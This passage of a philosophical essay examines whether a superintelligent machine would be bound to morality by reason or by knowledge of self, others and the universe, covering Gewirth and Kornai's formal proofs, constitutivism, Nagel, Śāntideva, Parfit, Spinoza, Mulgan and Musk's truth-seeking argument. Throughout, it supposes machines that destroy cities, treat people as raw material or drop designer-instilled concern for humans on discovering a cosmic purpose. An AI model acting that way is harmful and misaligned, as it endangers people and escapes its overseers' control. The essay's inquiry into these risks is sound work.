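A person can believe that he must have something and also accept that others may take it. Suppose two shipwrecked sailors swim towards a plank that will hold only one of them. Each needs the plank to live, but each can accept that the other "may" take it, in the sense that no rule forbids it, and still do everything he can to stop him. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that people can need things where there are no shared rules, but that claiming a right makes sense only where such rules exist.

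If the fifth step fails, the sixth does not bind the machine to morality. The machine can only generalise "I need my freedom" to "every agent needs its freedom". It already knew that, and probably used it to predict how people would resist.

A computer check of the argument helps to show where the moral content comes in. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated it into a formal language and used a proof assistant, a program that verifies proofs step by step, to confirm that the conclusion follows. The check takes an ordinary laptop less than a second. To make the proof go through, however, they had to spell out three premises that Gewirth had left unstated or put differently:

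- If an agent regards something as necessarily good, then it ought to be the case, provided that it is possible.
- Whatever ought to be the case also ought to be possible.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is no longer possible.

Given these, the proof is short. My freedom is a necessary good for me, so I ought to have it. It then ought to be possible for me to have it, so nobody ought to interfere with my freedom. In this formal language, having a right to something just means that nobody ought to interfere with it, so I have a right to my freedom.

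The first added premise introduces the "ought". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as an instrumental obligation, which suggests the "ought" in "if you want to live, you ought to hold on to the plank". But in their formal language an obligation doesn't belong to any particular agent, so advice to me about my own interests can become a demand on everyone else. The sailor can agree that he ought, for his own sake, to hold on, but he has no reason yet to agree that the other man ought to let him. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, so an agent can accept every step of it and still reject the first added premise without contradicting itself.

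### Kornai's theorem for machines

Kornai wanted a formal proof of Gewirth's principle because he hoped it would limit what an artificial general intelligence, a machine with at least human levels of autonomy and reasoning, could do. He compares this to a limit in geometry. No machine will ever square the circle with ruler and compass, because Ferdinand von Lindemann's nineteenth-century work on pi shows that it can't be done. We can be sure of this without knowing anything about the machine's goals or how it works. Kornai would like to be equally sure that no artificial general intelligence will violate people's basic freedom and well-being. If Gewirth's argument has no errors, he says, it will "trump" the orthogonality thesis for every machine that can follow the argument.

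Kornai expects the principle only to rule out the worst harms, not to make machines work for human benefit or preserve most of what people value. Bond, a critic of Gewirth, had complained that the argument turns wickedness into a sort of intellectual incompetence. Kornai answers that he hopes to prove exactly this, because more competent machines would then restrain less competent ones.

The comparison with geometry fails because a machine that rejects Lindemann's result still can't square the circle, whereas a machine that rejects Gewirth's principle, or accepts it but ignores it, can still destroy a city. Kornai recognises part of this problem. He admits that the pain of contradicting oneself is fairly mild, and that people put up with it whenever they eat cheesecake while thinking that they shouldn't. He also worries that a machine might not recognise human beings as agents, just as people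 who believed that goldfish had three-second memories saw no reason to value their well-being. The computer-checked proof doesn't resolve this worry, because it assumes that anything that is an agent from its own point of view is an agent from everyone else's.

Kornai suggests a further theorem as a remedy, though he doesn't claim to have it: no system of logic can outperform its rivals unless it also proves Gewirth's principle. Machines that respected the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage over machines that didn't. Even this theorem seems insufficient, since a machine could use the stronger logic, prove the principle, and go on making paperclips.

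Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) do not close that gap in the follow-up, *Safety without alignment*. They take the computer check as the formal proof that Kornai had called for. They want to base safety on a machine's ability to reason instead of on alignment, the usual approach of getting machines to share human values. They argue that as machines improve, values people have imposed on them may fade, while the machines' rationality can only increase.

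Kornai and colleagues then raise what they call Hume's problem. A realistic machine would have one part that deduces conclusions and another that pursues whatever it values, and the designers would have to decide which could overrule the other. In humans, either can overrule the other. Nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath, because the hindbrain takes over, yet people do volunteer for dangerous missions on principle. Kornai and colleagues have no solution, and propose to experiment with different designs in a closed environment where the machine can only prove theorems.

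This is much weaker than the original proposal. If Gewirth's principle governs a machine only when its builders put the deductive part in charge, then the machine's good conduct comes from how they built it. Another machine could reason just as well with its goals in charge and behave quite differently.

Kornai (2025), in *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, suggests that agents are easy to detect because they have to declare themselves. An agent submits to Gewirth's principle by saying that it can set its own goals, and Kornai thinks it wouldn't be hard to turn a language model into such an agent. But a language model can print that statement on request, so the statement is poor evidence that the model is an agent the principle could bind.

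### Korsgaard and Velleman on what action is

Gewirth's argument is an early example of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Agency is usually compared with chess. A person who moves her pieces wherever she likes isn't playing chess, so the rules bind everyone who plays. People can escape those rules by not playing, but constitutivists think that nobody can escape being an agent, and that the rules of agency therefore bind unconditionally.

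In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that people make themselves into unified agents by acting. Someone who is angry, hungry and ashamed has competing impulses. For what she does to be her own action, and not just the effect of the strongest impulse, she has to act on a principle she endorses. She has to will that principle as applying beyond this one occasion, because otherwise nothing would distinguish her from the impulse she happened to act on. Korsgaard takes this generality to be the beginning of Kant's universal law.

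So far this only requires the agent to be consistent with herself. Korsgaard tries to extend the argument to other people in her earlier book, *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that we get our reasons from the ways we think of ourselves, for instance as a mother, a doctor or a citizen. We need such identities only because we are human, that is, reflective creatures who can't act without reasons, so anyone who values one of them must also value her own humanity. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, and that nobody can have a reason that counts for her alone, so if my humanity gives me reasons, yours gives me reasons too.

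G. A. Cohen replied, in the same volume, with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code demands something hideous, he forces himself to do it, because he couldn't live with himself otherwise. Korsgaard answered that the Mafioso is under a real obligation of a kind, but that he would give up his identity as a Mafioso if he reflected far enough. But reflection seems to require this only if he already accepts that other people's reasons are also reasons for him.

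The paperclip maximizer is a harder case than the Mafioso. It is probably more unified than any human being, since it acts on the same principle every time and has no other impulses to control. It can also know that a man has an excellent reason to want to stay alive, and treat this as a fact about the man, like his weight. The machine doesn't seem to contradict itself in doing so, although Korsgaard's claim that reasons are public is meant to rule this out.

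J. David Velleman's version starts from the idea that belief aims at truth. A person who pictures herself as rich because the thought is pleasant, whatever the evidence, is daydreaming rather than believing. Velleman thinks that action has a built-in aim too, which is self-understanding. In an example from *Practical Reflection* (1989), you are walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly realise that you don't know what you are doing there, so you stop until you remember. On Velleman's view, people want to know what they are doing and why, so they tend to do what makes sense to them given who they are. Every agent would then want at least one kind of truth, and this desire would help to guide everything it did.

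Phil Clark describes Velleman as explaining first how practical reason can be objective and then how it supports morality. People have to make sense to one another as well as to themselves, sometimes for decades. This is easier with stable, shared ways of living, which Velleman thinks tend towards morality. The support is fairly loose, though, because an assassin can still make perfect sense to himself. So can a machine that thinks of itself as a paperclip maker while it melts down a bridge. If the machine doesn't need to make sense to anyone else, it isn't under this pressure towards morality.

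### The shmagent

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, makes a different objection, which would apply even if Korsgaard or Velleman could derive all of morality from the idea of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but without the aim that the theory says all agents have. If a philosopher tells it that it isn't really an agent, it can answer that it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". The rules of chess don't give anyone a reason to play chess. Enoch argues that the rules of agency likewise bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that this reason would have to come from somewhere else.

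Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency, unlike chess, covers every other activity, since taking up a game, playing it and leaving it are all things that agents do. A person also can't step outside agency to ask whether she should be an agent, because weighing reasons for acting is itself an exercise of agency. She can choose to stop being an agent for a few hours by taking a sleeping pill, but she makes that choice as an agent and has to remain one until she has swallowed the pill.

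Ferrero concludes that the shmagent can't make its complaint. If it is really asking for a reason, it is already an agent. If it is indifferent to reasons, the sounds it makes are no more of a challenge than those of a parrot reciting Enoch's speech. Enoch also imagines a half-hearted participant who can't leave the game but never accepts its aims. Ferrero answers that someone who pretends to play chess isn't playing chess, but someone who pretends to act is still acting.

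Ferrero himself states some of this reply's limits. He leaves aside whether any particular moral norm follows from agency, and he allows that when an agent asks whether it has reason to be an agent, the answer might not be yes. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) agrees that philosophers have overrated Enoch's objection, but argues that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

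Ferrero uses "agency" to mean the ability to act on reasons and to ask for and give them. If the paperclip maximizer can do all this, it can't escape the norms of agency, but it already follows the most obvious ones, such as choosing effective means and avoiding conflicting plans. Korsgaard has a richer idea of agency, which includes respect for others. But the more agency requires, the easier it is to imagine a capable machine that isn't an agent in that sense and loses nothing it cares about.

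Or the machine may not engage with reasons at all. This could be true of the short-sighted machine in the Oxford University Press post, which suggests that superintelligence might develop from programs for exploiting stock markets or fighting wars. Such a machine would be like Ferrero's parrot. He is right that a parrot can't refute constitutivism. But the people in the city are afraid that the machine will take their homes apart, and it can do that without arguing with them.

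### Cuneo's parallel with reasons for belief

Terence Cuneo's *The Normative Web* (2007) also compares morality with belief, but his argument doesn't depend on what agency is. Many philosophers doubt that there are moral facts because such facts would be very odd. J. L. Mackie, for example, found it hard to believe that the world contains demands that hold no matter what anyone wants. Cuneo replies that reasons for belief already work like this. If a skater hears the ice cracking, she has a reason to believe that it is thin, however much she would rather not believe it. His core argument is short:

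1. If there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what anyone has reason to believe.
2. There are facts about what people have reason to believe.
3. So there are moral facts.

The first premise rests on the claim that facts about reasons for belief share whatever features make moral facts seem objectionable. The second premise is awkward to deny, because anyone who denies it can't also claim that we have good reason to believe her. Denying it might seem especially awkward for a superintelligence, which forms its beliefs by following the evidence better than anyone.

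Chris Heathwood rejects the first premise in "Moral and Epistemic Open-Question Arguments" (2009). He thinks that reasons for belief come down to ordinary facts about what is likely given the evidence. Once the skater knows that, given her evidence, the ice is very likely thin, it makes little sense for her to wonder whether she has evidential reason to believe it is. By contrast, someone can know that an act would produce the most pleasure and still sensibly ask whether it is morally right.

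Jonas Olson is willing to give up the second premise if it means that some reasons for belief bind people whatever their aims. In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), he defends the view that people use moral claims to state facts but that none of these claims is true, and he denies that this view defeats itself. He says an argument can show that a theory is true even if people are not required to believe it. When people talk about what we have reason to believe, they may only be applying a standard, as they do when they call a chess move correct.

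Christopher Cowie argues in "Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work" (2014) that Cuneo's kind of argument either fails or isn't needed. Presumably there is some evidence that binding reasons for belief exist. If the same evidence supports moral reasons, we could cite it directly, without the comparison to belief. If it doesn't, the two cases differ and the argument fails. This seems a little hasty, since the comparison can still answer an objection. Someone who is sure that binding reasons for belief exist, on whatever grounds, can no longer dismiss moral reasons merely because they would be odd.

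Heathwood's reply is the most useful one for thinking about a machine. To predict that the ice will break, a paperclip maximizer has to work out what the cracking sound makes likely, but it doesn't have to think that it ought to believe the result. It keeps its beliefs accurate only because mistakes would leave it with fewer paperclips. Cuneo could answer that evidence supports a belief even when the belief is useless. A machine that agreed, and took this support to be a binding reason, would have one less ground for rejecting moral reasons. It would still have to find out what those reasons were, and Cuneo's argument doesn't give it a motive to act on them.

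## Arguments from seeing what is real about self, others and the universe

Some philosophers have looked for morality in what a mind knows about the world, rather than in how it reasons, as Kant and his successors did. They think selfish people have made a factual mistake, which may be treating others as less real than themselves, believing in a self that doesn't exist, or misunderstanding the universe they live in. If so, the knowledge that makes people good may be knowledge of minds, persons and nature rather than of special moral facts. A paperclip maximizer would presumably pick up this knowledge as it learned about the world.

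### Other people are as real as oneself

If a stranger stands on your foot, you want him to move, and you also think he has a reason to move. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel builds a theory on this belief about reasons. You seem to treat your pain as a reason for other people to act, so you should treat their pain as a reason for you to act.

Nagel calls a reason subjective if it is a reason only for a particular person, and objective if it is a reason for anyone. On his view, as Korsgaard explains it, if it is good for me to have something, then it must also be good absolutely that I have it. Simplified, his argument runs:

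1. I am one person among others who are equally real.
2. So whatever I judge about myself, I must also be able to judge impersonally, about the person I happen to be, leaving out the information that he is me.
3. When I judge that I have a reason to get rid of my headache, I accept a justification for acting, and this can move me to act.
4. So the impersonal judgement that this person has a reason to get rid of his headache must also be able to move me.
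5. If the reason were only subjective, the impersonal judgement couldn't do this, because it would give nobody else any grounds for wanting his headache gone.
6. So the reason is objective, and I have some reason to relieve anybody's headache.

Nagel accuses people who reject the conclusion of practical solipsism. They usually accept that other minds exist, but in his view they can't make the same judgements about other people's reasons that they make about their own.

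He had already made a similar argument about time. If I will be in Italy in six weeks, I will have a reason to speak Italian then, and that gives me a reason to start learning now, whether or not I feel like it. If I denied this, I would be failing to see the present as one time among others.

An egoist can resist the argument at the fourth step. He can judge impersonally that everyone has a reason to look after their own interests. He applies this principle to other people as he does to himself, so he seems to accept that they are real. He denies only that a judgement about someone else's reasons has to move him. Nicholas Sturgeon published a detailed criticism of Nagel's argument in 1974, and Nagel abandoned the argument, as William Thomas (2026) recounts in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*. Powell argues in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* that any argument of this kind must fail.

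Nagel claims less in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He still thinks that a severe headache gives anyone a reason to want it gone. But if I badly want to climb Kilimanjaro, he says, not everyone has a reason to want me to succeed. He now relies on what pain is like for the person who has it. Pain seems simply bad to her, and it would seem no less dreadful if she set aside the fact that it was hers. This argument is more plausible than the original proof, but someone who knows about pain only from the outside could miss what it relies on. Even in the first book, Nagel didn't claim to have shown that moral scepticism is impossible. He thought he could only show how much else a sceptic would have to give up.

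Thomas tries to revive the stronger argument. He imagines an impersonal being that knows every fact, including what each person's experience is like, and controls what everyone does. It has no reason to favour one person, A, over another, B. Thomas argues that if it then "jumps" into A's mind, it learns nothing new by thinking "I am A and not B", because it already knew that A has the experience of being A. He concludes that it has gained no reason to put A's interests first.

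The claim that it learns nothing is doubtful. In a 1979 example, David Lewis imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One throws down manna from the tallest mountain, and the other throws down thunderbolts from the coldest mountain. Neither knows which god he is, and it seems he would learn something by finding out. Thomas could reply that this knowledge is irrelevant to whose interests count.

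Even then, his conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Thomas himself distinguishes having a reason to promote everyone's interests equally from merely having no reason to favour anyone. His impersonal being only lacks a reason to favour anyone, so it could let everyone starve and still treat them equally.

A paperclip maximizer doesn't favour itself. It can accept that people are as real as it is and treat them as it treats itself, as a possible source of metal for paperclips.

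### Śāntideva on suffering without an owner

Buddhist philosophers think the mistake lies in people's idea of themselves. The Indian monk Śāntideva, who probably lived between the late seventh and mid-eighth centuries (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), wrote the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a long poem. It describes the path of the bodhisattva, a person who seeks awakening for the sake of all beings.

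In the eighth chapter, an objector says that he protects himself from pain because he will feel it, but he won't feel anyone else's. Śāntideva replies that the objector won't feel his own future pain either, because the person who will feel it is not the person who is here now. He also points out that a hand protects a foot even though the foot's pain isn't the hand's.

In verse 8.101, in the Bodhicitta website's translation, he compares what people call "myself" to a line of ants or a marching army. An army can look like one thing, but there are only the soldiers. Over three verses the argument goes roughly like this:

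1. A person is a series of mental and physical events, and only seems to be a single thing.
2. So nobody really owns any suffering.
3. So if suffering should be prevented, this is because it is suffering, and it makes no difference whose it seems to be.
4. Everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented.
5. So we should prevent all of it, wherever it occurs.

In *Altruism and reality*, Williams (1998) published the objection that has dominated discussion since. His essay is subtitled "How Śāntideva Destroyed the Bodhisattva Path". Williams argues that if Śāntideva denies only that people have a permanent, unchanging soul, then ordinary people still exist, and one of them can say that this toothache is his and deal with it first. If Śāntideva denies that persons exist in any sense, then there is nobody for a bodhisattva to help, and no bodhisattva either. Williams also doubts that there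 could be a pain that nobody feels.

Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, notes that Williams allows Śāntideva a possible reply, which is to accept persons as a conventional truth, meaning a useful way of talking. Williams thinks this would bring selfishness back, but Wetlesen points out that Williams seems to assume a conventional person has to be an individual. If persons are conventional, we could perhaps draw their boundaries more widely, as members of a close family do when they say "we".

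Mark Siderits defends the argument differently in *The Reality of Altruism* (2000). He thinks the idea of a person is useful because each body is usually best placed to prevent its own later pain. On his view, we teach children to look after their future selves because this reduces suffering, and we should help strangers for the same reason. Harris (2011) examines this reconstruction and two others in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* and finds none convincing.

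Siderits and Śāntideva both have to assume that suffering is worth preventing. In verse 8.103, as the same site translates it, Śāntideva admits that if suffering is not to be avoided, then people shouldn't avoid their own either. So anyone who accepts that there is no self can consistently care about all suffering or about none. Śāntideva chooses the first because all beings agree in wanting to avoid sorrow. That is a good answer for people who have suffered, but it might not persuade a machine that never has.

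Harris suggests that understanding no-self may help people who have already chosen the bodhisattva's path to follow it, and perhaps Śāntideva never meant to prove that his readers ought to be altruistic. But Lele, in *The Metaphysical Basis of Śāntideva's Ethics*, maintains that several of the poem's claims about reality are premises for conclusions about how to live. Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) report that an anonymous editor appears to have added the passages on ownerless suffering later.

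### Schopenhauer on compassion

In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), Arthur Schopenhauer, who admired Buddhism, argues that human beings act from egoism, malice or compassion, and that only compassion gives an action moral worth. When a person feels compassion, another creature's suffering moves them directly, as their own would. Schopenhauer finds this mysterious, since the person is not that creature and can't feel its pain.

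Schopenhauer's explanation is also metaphysical. He argues that there can be many things only if they are in different places or times. Following Kant, he thinks that space and time belong to how things appear to us, so reality in itself is not divided into individuals. A cruel man sees himself as entirely separate from everyone else, which Schopenhauer considers an illusion. On this view, a compassionate man recognizes, however dimly, that he and everyone else are the same being.

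Even if this is true, it isn't clear that it supports kindness. People harm themselves for something they want, as when they have a tooth pulled or ruin their knees running marathons. If there were really only one being, melting down a city would be like pulling a tooth, a harm to that being that a big enough benefit might justify. The people in the city would object that they are being harmed for somebody else's benefit, but this objection holds only if they and the beneficiary are separate beings.

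Schopenhauer didn't think the insight always leads people to help others. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he describes people who see through the illusion of separateness so completely that they stop wanting anything, even to go on living, and he considers this the highest wisdom. He also denied that philosophy can make anyone good, because he thought character was inborn. In his view, instruction can correct a person's beliefs about how to get what he wants but can't change what he wants. He thought kind people usually have no theory about space and time, and that learning the theory wouldn't make a cruel person any less cruel.

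### Parfit on personal identity

The English philosopher Derek Parfit reached a view close to the Buddhist one without claiming mystical insight. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he defends reductionism about personal identity, the view that a person's existence over time consists in connections between physical and mental events, such as memories and intentions, and that there is no further fact about whether a later person is the same person.

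In one of his arguments, Parfit imagines that surgeons divide my brain and put each half into a new body. Two people wake up, and both remember my life and have my character. I can't be identical to both, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim to be me. So it seems that I have not survived. But if only one half had been transplanted successfully, I would have survived in that body, and Parfit thinks that a double success can't be as bad as death. He concludes that what matters in survival is psychological connection, and that identity matters much less than people think.

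Parfit argues that psychological connection comes in degrees and weakens over the years. A person is therefore less closely tied to their future self than they had supposed, and their separation from other people matters less. Parfit found this liberating. He says he became less concerned about the rest of his own life and his death, and more concerned about the lives of others.

His report is evidence that reductionism can make someone less selfish, but it doesn't follow that reductionism should. Suppose a man stops paying into his pension because he thinks the pensioner will barely be him. He might give the money to famine relief, or he might spend it on dinner. Experiments in the United States have found signs of both reactions. Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) found that people who expect to change more over time give more to others, while Bartels and Urminsky (2011) linked the same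 expectation to impatient spending.

Parfit also discusses what he calls the Extreme Claim, that if reductionism is true, nobody has any reason to care about their own future. He thinks people can reasonably accept or deny this. Someone who accepted it would treat her later self as most people treat strangers, and she could do that without treating strangers any better.

Susan Wolf objected that reductionism doesn't affect what we should care about. She argued that we have reasons to value people and their lives as wholes, and that we keep these reasons after learning what persons are made of, just as a pianist still has reason to value a piano after learning that it is mostly empty space. Harris (2018) thinks that this objection probably works against Parfit and that it also applies to Śāntideva, but that Buddhists can answer it with their claims about impermanence and suffering. Their answer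 would then depend on these claims as well as on the absence of a self.

### Tibetan monastics and the fear of death

In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested whether people who deny the self fear death less and give more to others. They surveyed Tibetan monastics training at monasteries in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. Several hundred to over 1,500 people answered each set of questions.

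Participants rated how connected they would be to themselves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also rated how much they agreed that a core self stays the same throughout life. Another scale measured fear of death, with four items on fear of the self's destruction.

For the test of generosity, participants imagined that they had six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could take it or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, as the benefit to the stranger rose from a month or less to more than five years. The last column below gives the percentage who kept the medicine every time.

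| Group | Connectedness (0–100) | Core self (1–7) | Fear of self's destruction (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (non-religious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (non-religious) |

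The monastics denied the self most firmly, and 95 per cent said they used this doctrine to cope with death. They were also the most afraid of the self's destruction and the least willing to give up the medicine. Nichols and colleagues had predicted the opposite. When they asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should answer the fear questions, their average answer was 2.23.

The monastics were more afraid of losing the self, but not of death overall. Their choices about the medicine were hypothetical, and some of them may have thought a monk's life would do more good than a stranger's. They may also have been more honest, though Nichols and colleagues see no reason to think all the other groups were less honest. The groups differed in much besides doctrine, so the study can't show that Buddhist training caused the fear.

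Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics didn't believe the doctrine deeply enough. Remembering an experience makes people feel that they were there, whatever they believe about the self. Tibetan philosophers distinguish a belief in the self that comes from bad philosophy, which argument can remove, from an inborn sense of self, which only long meditation can remove. None of the participants was a long-term meditator. When the monastics rated their connection to themselves in five years, all of them answered zero, which looks like the answer they had been taught to give.

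That explanation may be right, but like McDowell's account of virtue, it needs a test of understanding other than good conduct. Nichols and colleagues propose studying experienced meditators, whom researchers could identify by their years of practice rather than their kindness. For now, the study is good evidence that sincerely asserting the doctrine and relying on it for comfort are not enough.

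### Prompting a language model with Buddhist principles

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, want to build contemplative insight into AI systems. They propose four principles:

- mindfulness, or continuous awareness of one's own mental processes
- emptiness, the idea that beliefs and goals are provisional and have no fixed essence
- non-duality, which dissolves the strict boundary between self and other
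- boundless care for the flourishing of all beings

They suggest that an AI which understands how beings depend on one another will naturally prioritize the well-being of all. This is close to Śāntideva's argument, but they list care as a separate principle. A machine that held all its goals lightly would also be less committed to kindness, and they say care is needed to turn the openness of the other three principles into active benevolence.

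For a first test, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, 100 potentially harmful requests from a safety benchmark. They sent each request on its own and with six different sets of contemplative instructions. GPT-4o also graded the answers, from 0 to 100. Answers to the unmodified requests averaged 59.4. Instructions that combined all four principles raised the average to 74.7, boundless care alone to 71.6, non-duality alone to 71.3, and emptiness alone to 64.7. The gain for emptiness was not statistically significant, possibly because the analysis treated the answers as separate samples. Every condition used the same 100 requests, so a paired comparison might have detected a smaller gain.

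The scores are hard to interpret because wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40 per cent of the total, so an answer could gain many points by being warmer without being any safer. When a user asked for help with cheating on a test, neither model gave it. The unmodified model refused, while the model with the boundless care instructions sympathised, steered the user away from cheating and suggested emailing the teacher. The second answer is probably more useful to a student.

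The instructions also included values. The boundless care prompt included an instruction to put the relief of suffering first, and the non-duality prompt included the claim that harming others harms the whole. The emptiness prompt was closest to a pure claim about reality, and it had the smallest effect. This result can show that a model writes kinder answers when asked to think kindly. To show that insight into the self produces care, Laukkonen and colleagues would need to give a model the insight without asking for care, and see how it behaves unprompted. They describe the experiment as a pilot and hope to move on to training methods that change the model itself.

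### Spinoza on people who live by reason

The seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza tried to derive cooperation from self-interest. Spinoza's *Ethics*, published in 1677 after his death, is set out like a geometry textbook, with numbered propositions and proofs. By "good" he means whatever we know for certain to be useful to us. The argument that matters here comes in the fourth part, *Of Human Bondage, or the Strength of the Emotions*:

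1. Everything strives to stay in existence, and each person pursues what is useful to her.
2. So far as a mind reasons, what it strives for is to understand, and the highest thing it can understand is God, which for Spinoza is another name for Nature.
3. Everyone can have this good at once, because one person's understanding leaves no less for anybody else.
4. People come into conflict through passions such as envy, which outside causes produce in them. So far as they live by reason, they act from the human nature they share, so they agree (proposition 35).
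5. Nothing is therefore more useful to a person than other people who live by reason, and she will want for them the understanding that she wants for herself (proposition 37).

Spinoza contrasts this with loving something that only one person can have. People who love such a thing enjoy praising it but fear that others will believe them. For example, an art collector may praise a painting while hoping that nobody else bids on it, whereas a mathematician has no such reason to keep quiet about a theorem.

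She may have other reasons, such as wanting the credit, which Spinoza would attribute to passion. A more serious problem is that minds may have to compete for the resources they need to understand things. Two astronomers can share a discovery but may both want the telescope on the same night. Bostrom's machine that calculates the digits of pi deprives others by using all the available matter to calculate the next digit, not by knowing the digits it already has.

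Spinoza also doubts that knowledge controls conduct. According to proposition 14, a true knowledge of good and evil can restrain an emotion only by being a stronger emotion itself, not by being true. He illustrates the limits of truth with the sun, which looks about two hundred feet away even to someone who knows the real distance. Desires can outlast knowledge in the same way, and Spinoza quotes Ovid's line about seeing the better path and following the worse.

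Of the four links from knowledge to good conduct, he accepts the third and denies that the fourth holds automatically. He thinks that knowing something is good or bad just is the pleasure or pain it gives us, so far as we are conscious of it. This knowledge therefore always comes with a motive, but outside causes can easily produce stronger ones, particularly when the good is in the future. In the last part of the book, he explains how reason can still gain some power over the emotions.

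Spinoza's argument relies on the nature that human beings share, so even perfectly rational minds might not agree if they had different natures. In a note to proposition 37, he dismisses the rule against killing animals as superstition and "womanish pity". He doesn't deny that animals feel, but says people may use them as they please because their nature is different from ours. Since he measures a being's right by its power, he adds that people have far greater rights over animals than animals have over people.

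If a superintelligence had a different nature from ours and much greater power, Spinoza would have to say that it could use people as we use cattle. It could understand everything, including our suffering, and by his standards make no mistake in treating us this way. A defender might reply that all reasoning minds share a nature, whatever they are made of. Spinoza thinks knowledge of God belongs to the essence of the human mind, so another mind with this knowledge would share something important with ours. But he also treats bodies and emotions as part of a creature's nature, and it is hard to see why a machine's would be like ours.

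Current AI systems can be similarly skilled at strategic reasoning and still act very differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports results for 25 models on 38 games. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The models scored similarly on strategic depth, but in this game, with the same instructions, one model cooperated in 1.5 per cent of its choices and another in 71.5 per cent. This suggests that shared skill at strategy won't produce the harmony Spinoza describes, though it doesn't refute his proposition 35, because he would not accept skill at games as living by reason.

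### Machines that discover a cosmic purpose

Spinoza's wise person finds order in the universe but no purpose. He thought people imagine that Nature has goals because they have goals themselves, as when they build houses. In the Oxford University Press post, Tim Mulgan considers what might follow if Spinoza was wrong about purpose. He points out that even followers of Hume expect every rational agent to want knowledge, because knowledge helps with almost any goal. Superintelligences would not be satisfied with our shallow understanding of the universe. While looking for a deeper one, they might discover a God, or a reason why the universe exists. Perhaps this discovery would transform any rational agent's desires, as seeing Plato's Form of the Good would, so that it freely gave up its old goals. A machine that could reprogram itself might change far more thoroughly than a human convert.

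Mulgan offers this only as a possible route to agreement. A paperclip maximizer might stop investigating long before it got that far. It also isn't obvious that learning the purpose of the universe would make anyone adopt it. In "The Absurd" (1971), Nagel imagines people learning that other creatures are raising them for food. They would then know what their lives were for, but they probably wouldn't adopt that purpose as their own. Mulgan needs a purpose that attracts anyone who understands it, and he doesn't explain why it would.

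He is more worried about what happens if the route works. He thinks it is wishful to assume, as people tend to, that any God a machine discovered would care about human beings. *Purpose in the Universe* (2015) defends the view that the universe has a purpose to which humanity is irrelevant. Machines that found such a purpose might set us aside for its sake, though reluctantly if their designers had made them friendly.

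Mulgan argues that a machine can reliably look after people only if it knows first-hand what it is like to have goals that can fail and experiences that can hurt. Such a machine would have to be a rational agent, and a rational agent that learned of a cosmic purpose might adopt it. A cruder machine might never be capable of that. So an attempt to build a friendly superintelligence might leave people worse off than if its designers had left its values alone. This could happen only if there is a cosmic purpose that leaves people out, and if learning of it overrides the concern for people that the designers worked hard to instil. Mulgan doesn't estimate how likely this is.

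## The view that a mind devoted to truth will be good

Mulgan's machines seek a deeper understanding of the universe because knowledge helps with almost any goal. Elon Musk wants to build a machine that seeks this understanding for its own sake. He founded xAI to develop the AI model Grok, and SpaceX, the rocket company he runs, took over xAI in February 2026. Musk doesn't expect people to stay in control of machines far more intelligent than themselves, so he thinks nearly everything depends on those machines' goals.

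He proposes that designers give the machine a desire for truth, and he argues that a wish for humanity to survive follows from that desire.

### Musk's argument

Musk gave the fullest version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. People can build an AI whose basic goal is to understand the universe.
2. A mind can't understand the universe if it is deluded or doesn't exist, so this AI will be rigorously truth-seeking and will want intelligence to last and spread.
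3. It will be curious about everything, including what becomes of humanity.
4. Humans are more interesting than rocks. Eliminating them would yield only a few more robots or solar cells, and would destroy the information that humanity carries.
5. So the AI will preserve humanity and want to see it develop.

He also warns that people can make an AI "go insane and do terrible things" if they make it say things it doesn't believe or give it principles that contradict each other.

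Musk repeated the short version throughout the year. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* quotes him as saying his intuition is that a maximally curious and truth-seeking AI is the safest kind. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a July interview with The Economist, he said he expected humans to lose control within ten years. A transcript by the transcription service Cockatoo has him saying that a truth-seeking AI "will foster humanity". He told Patel that these are only probabilities, and that trying is better than not trying.

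SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, defines truth seeking as the "relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", grounded in evidence and logic. The definition doesn't mention how to treat people, so any concern for them has to come from the rest of the argument.

### Training a machine to want the truth

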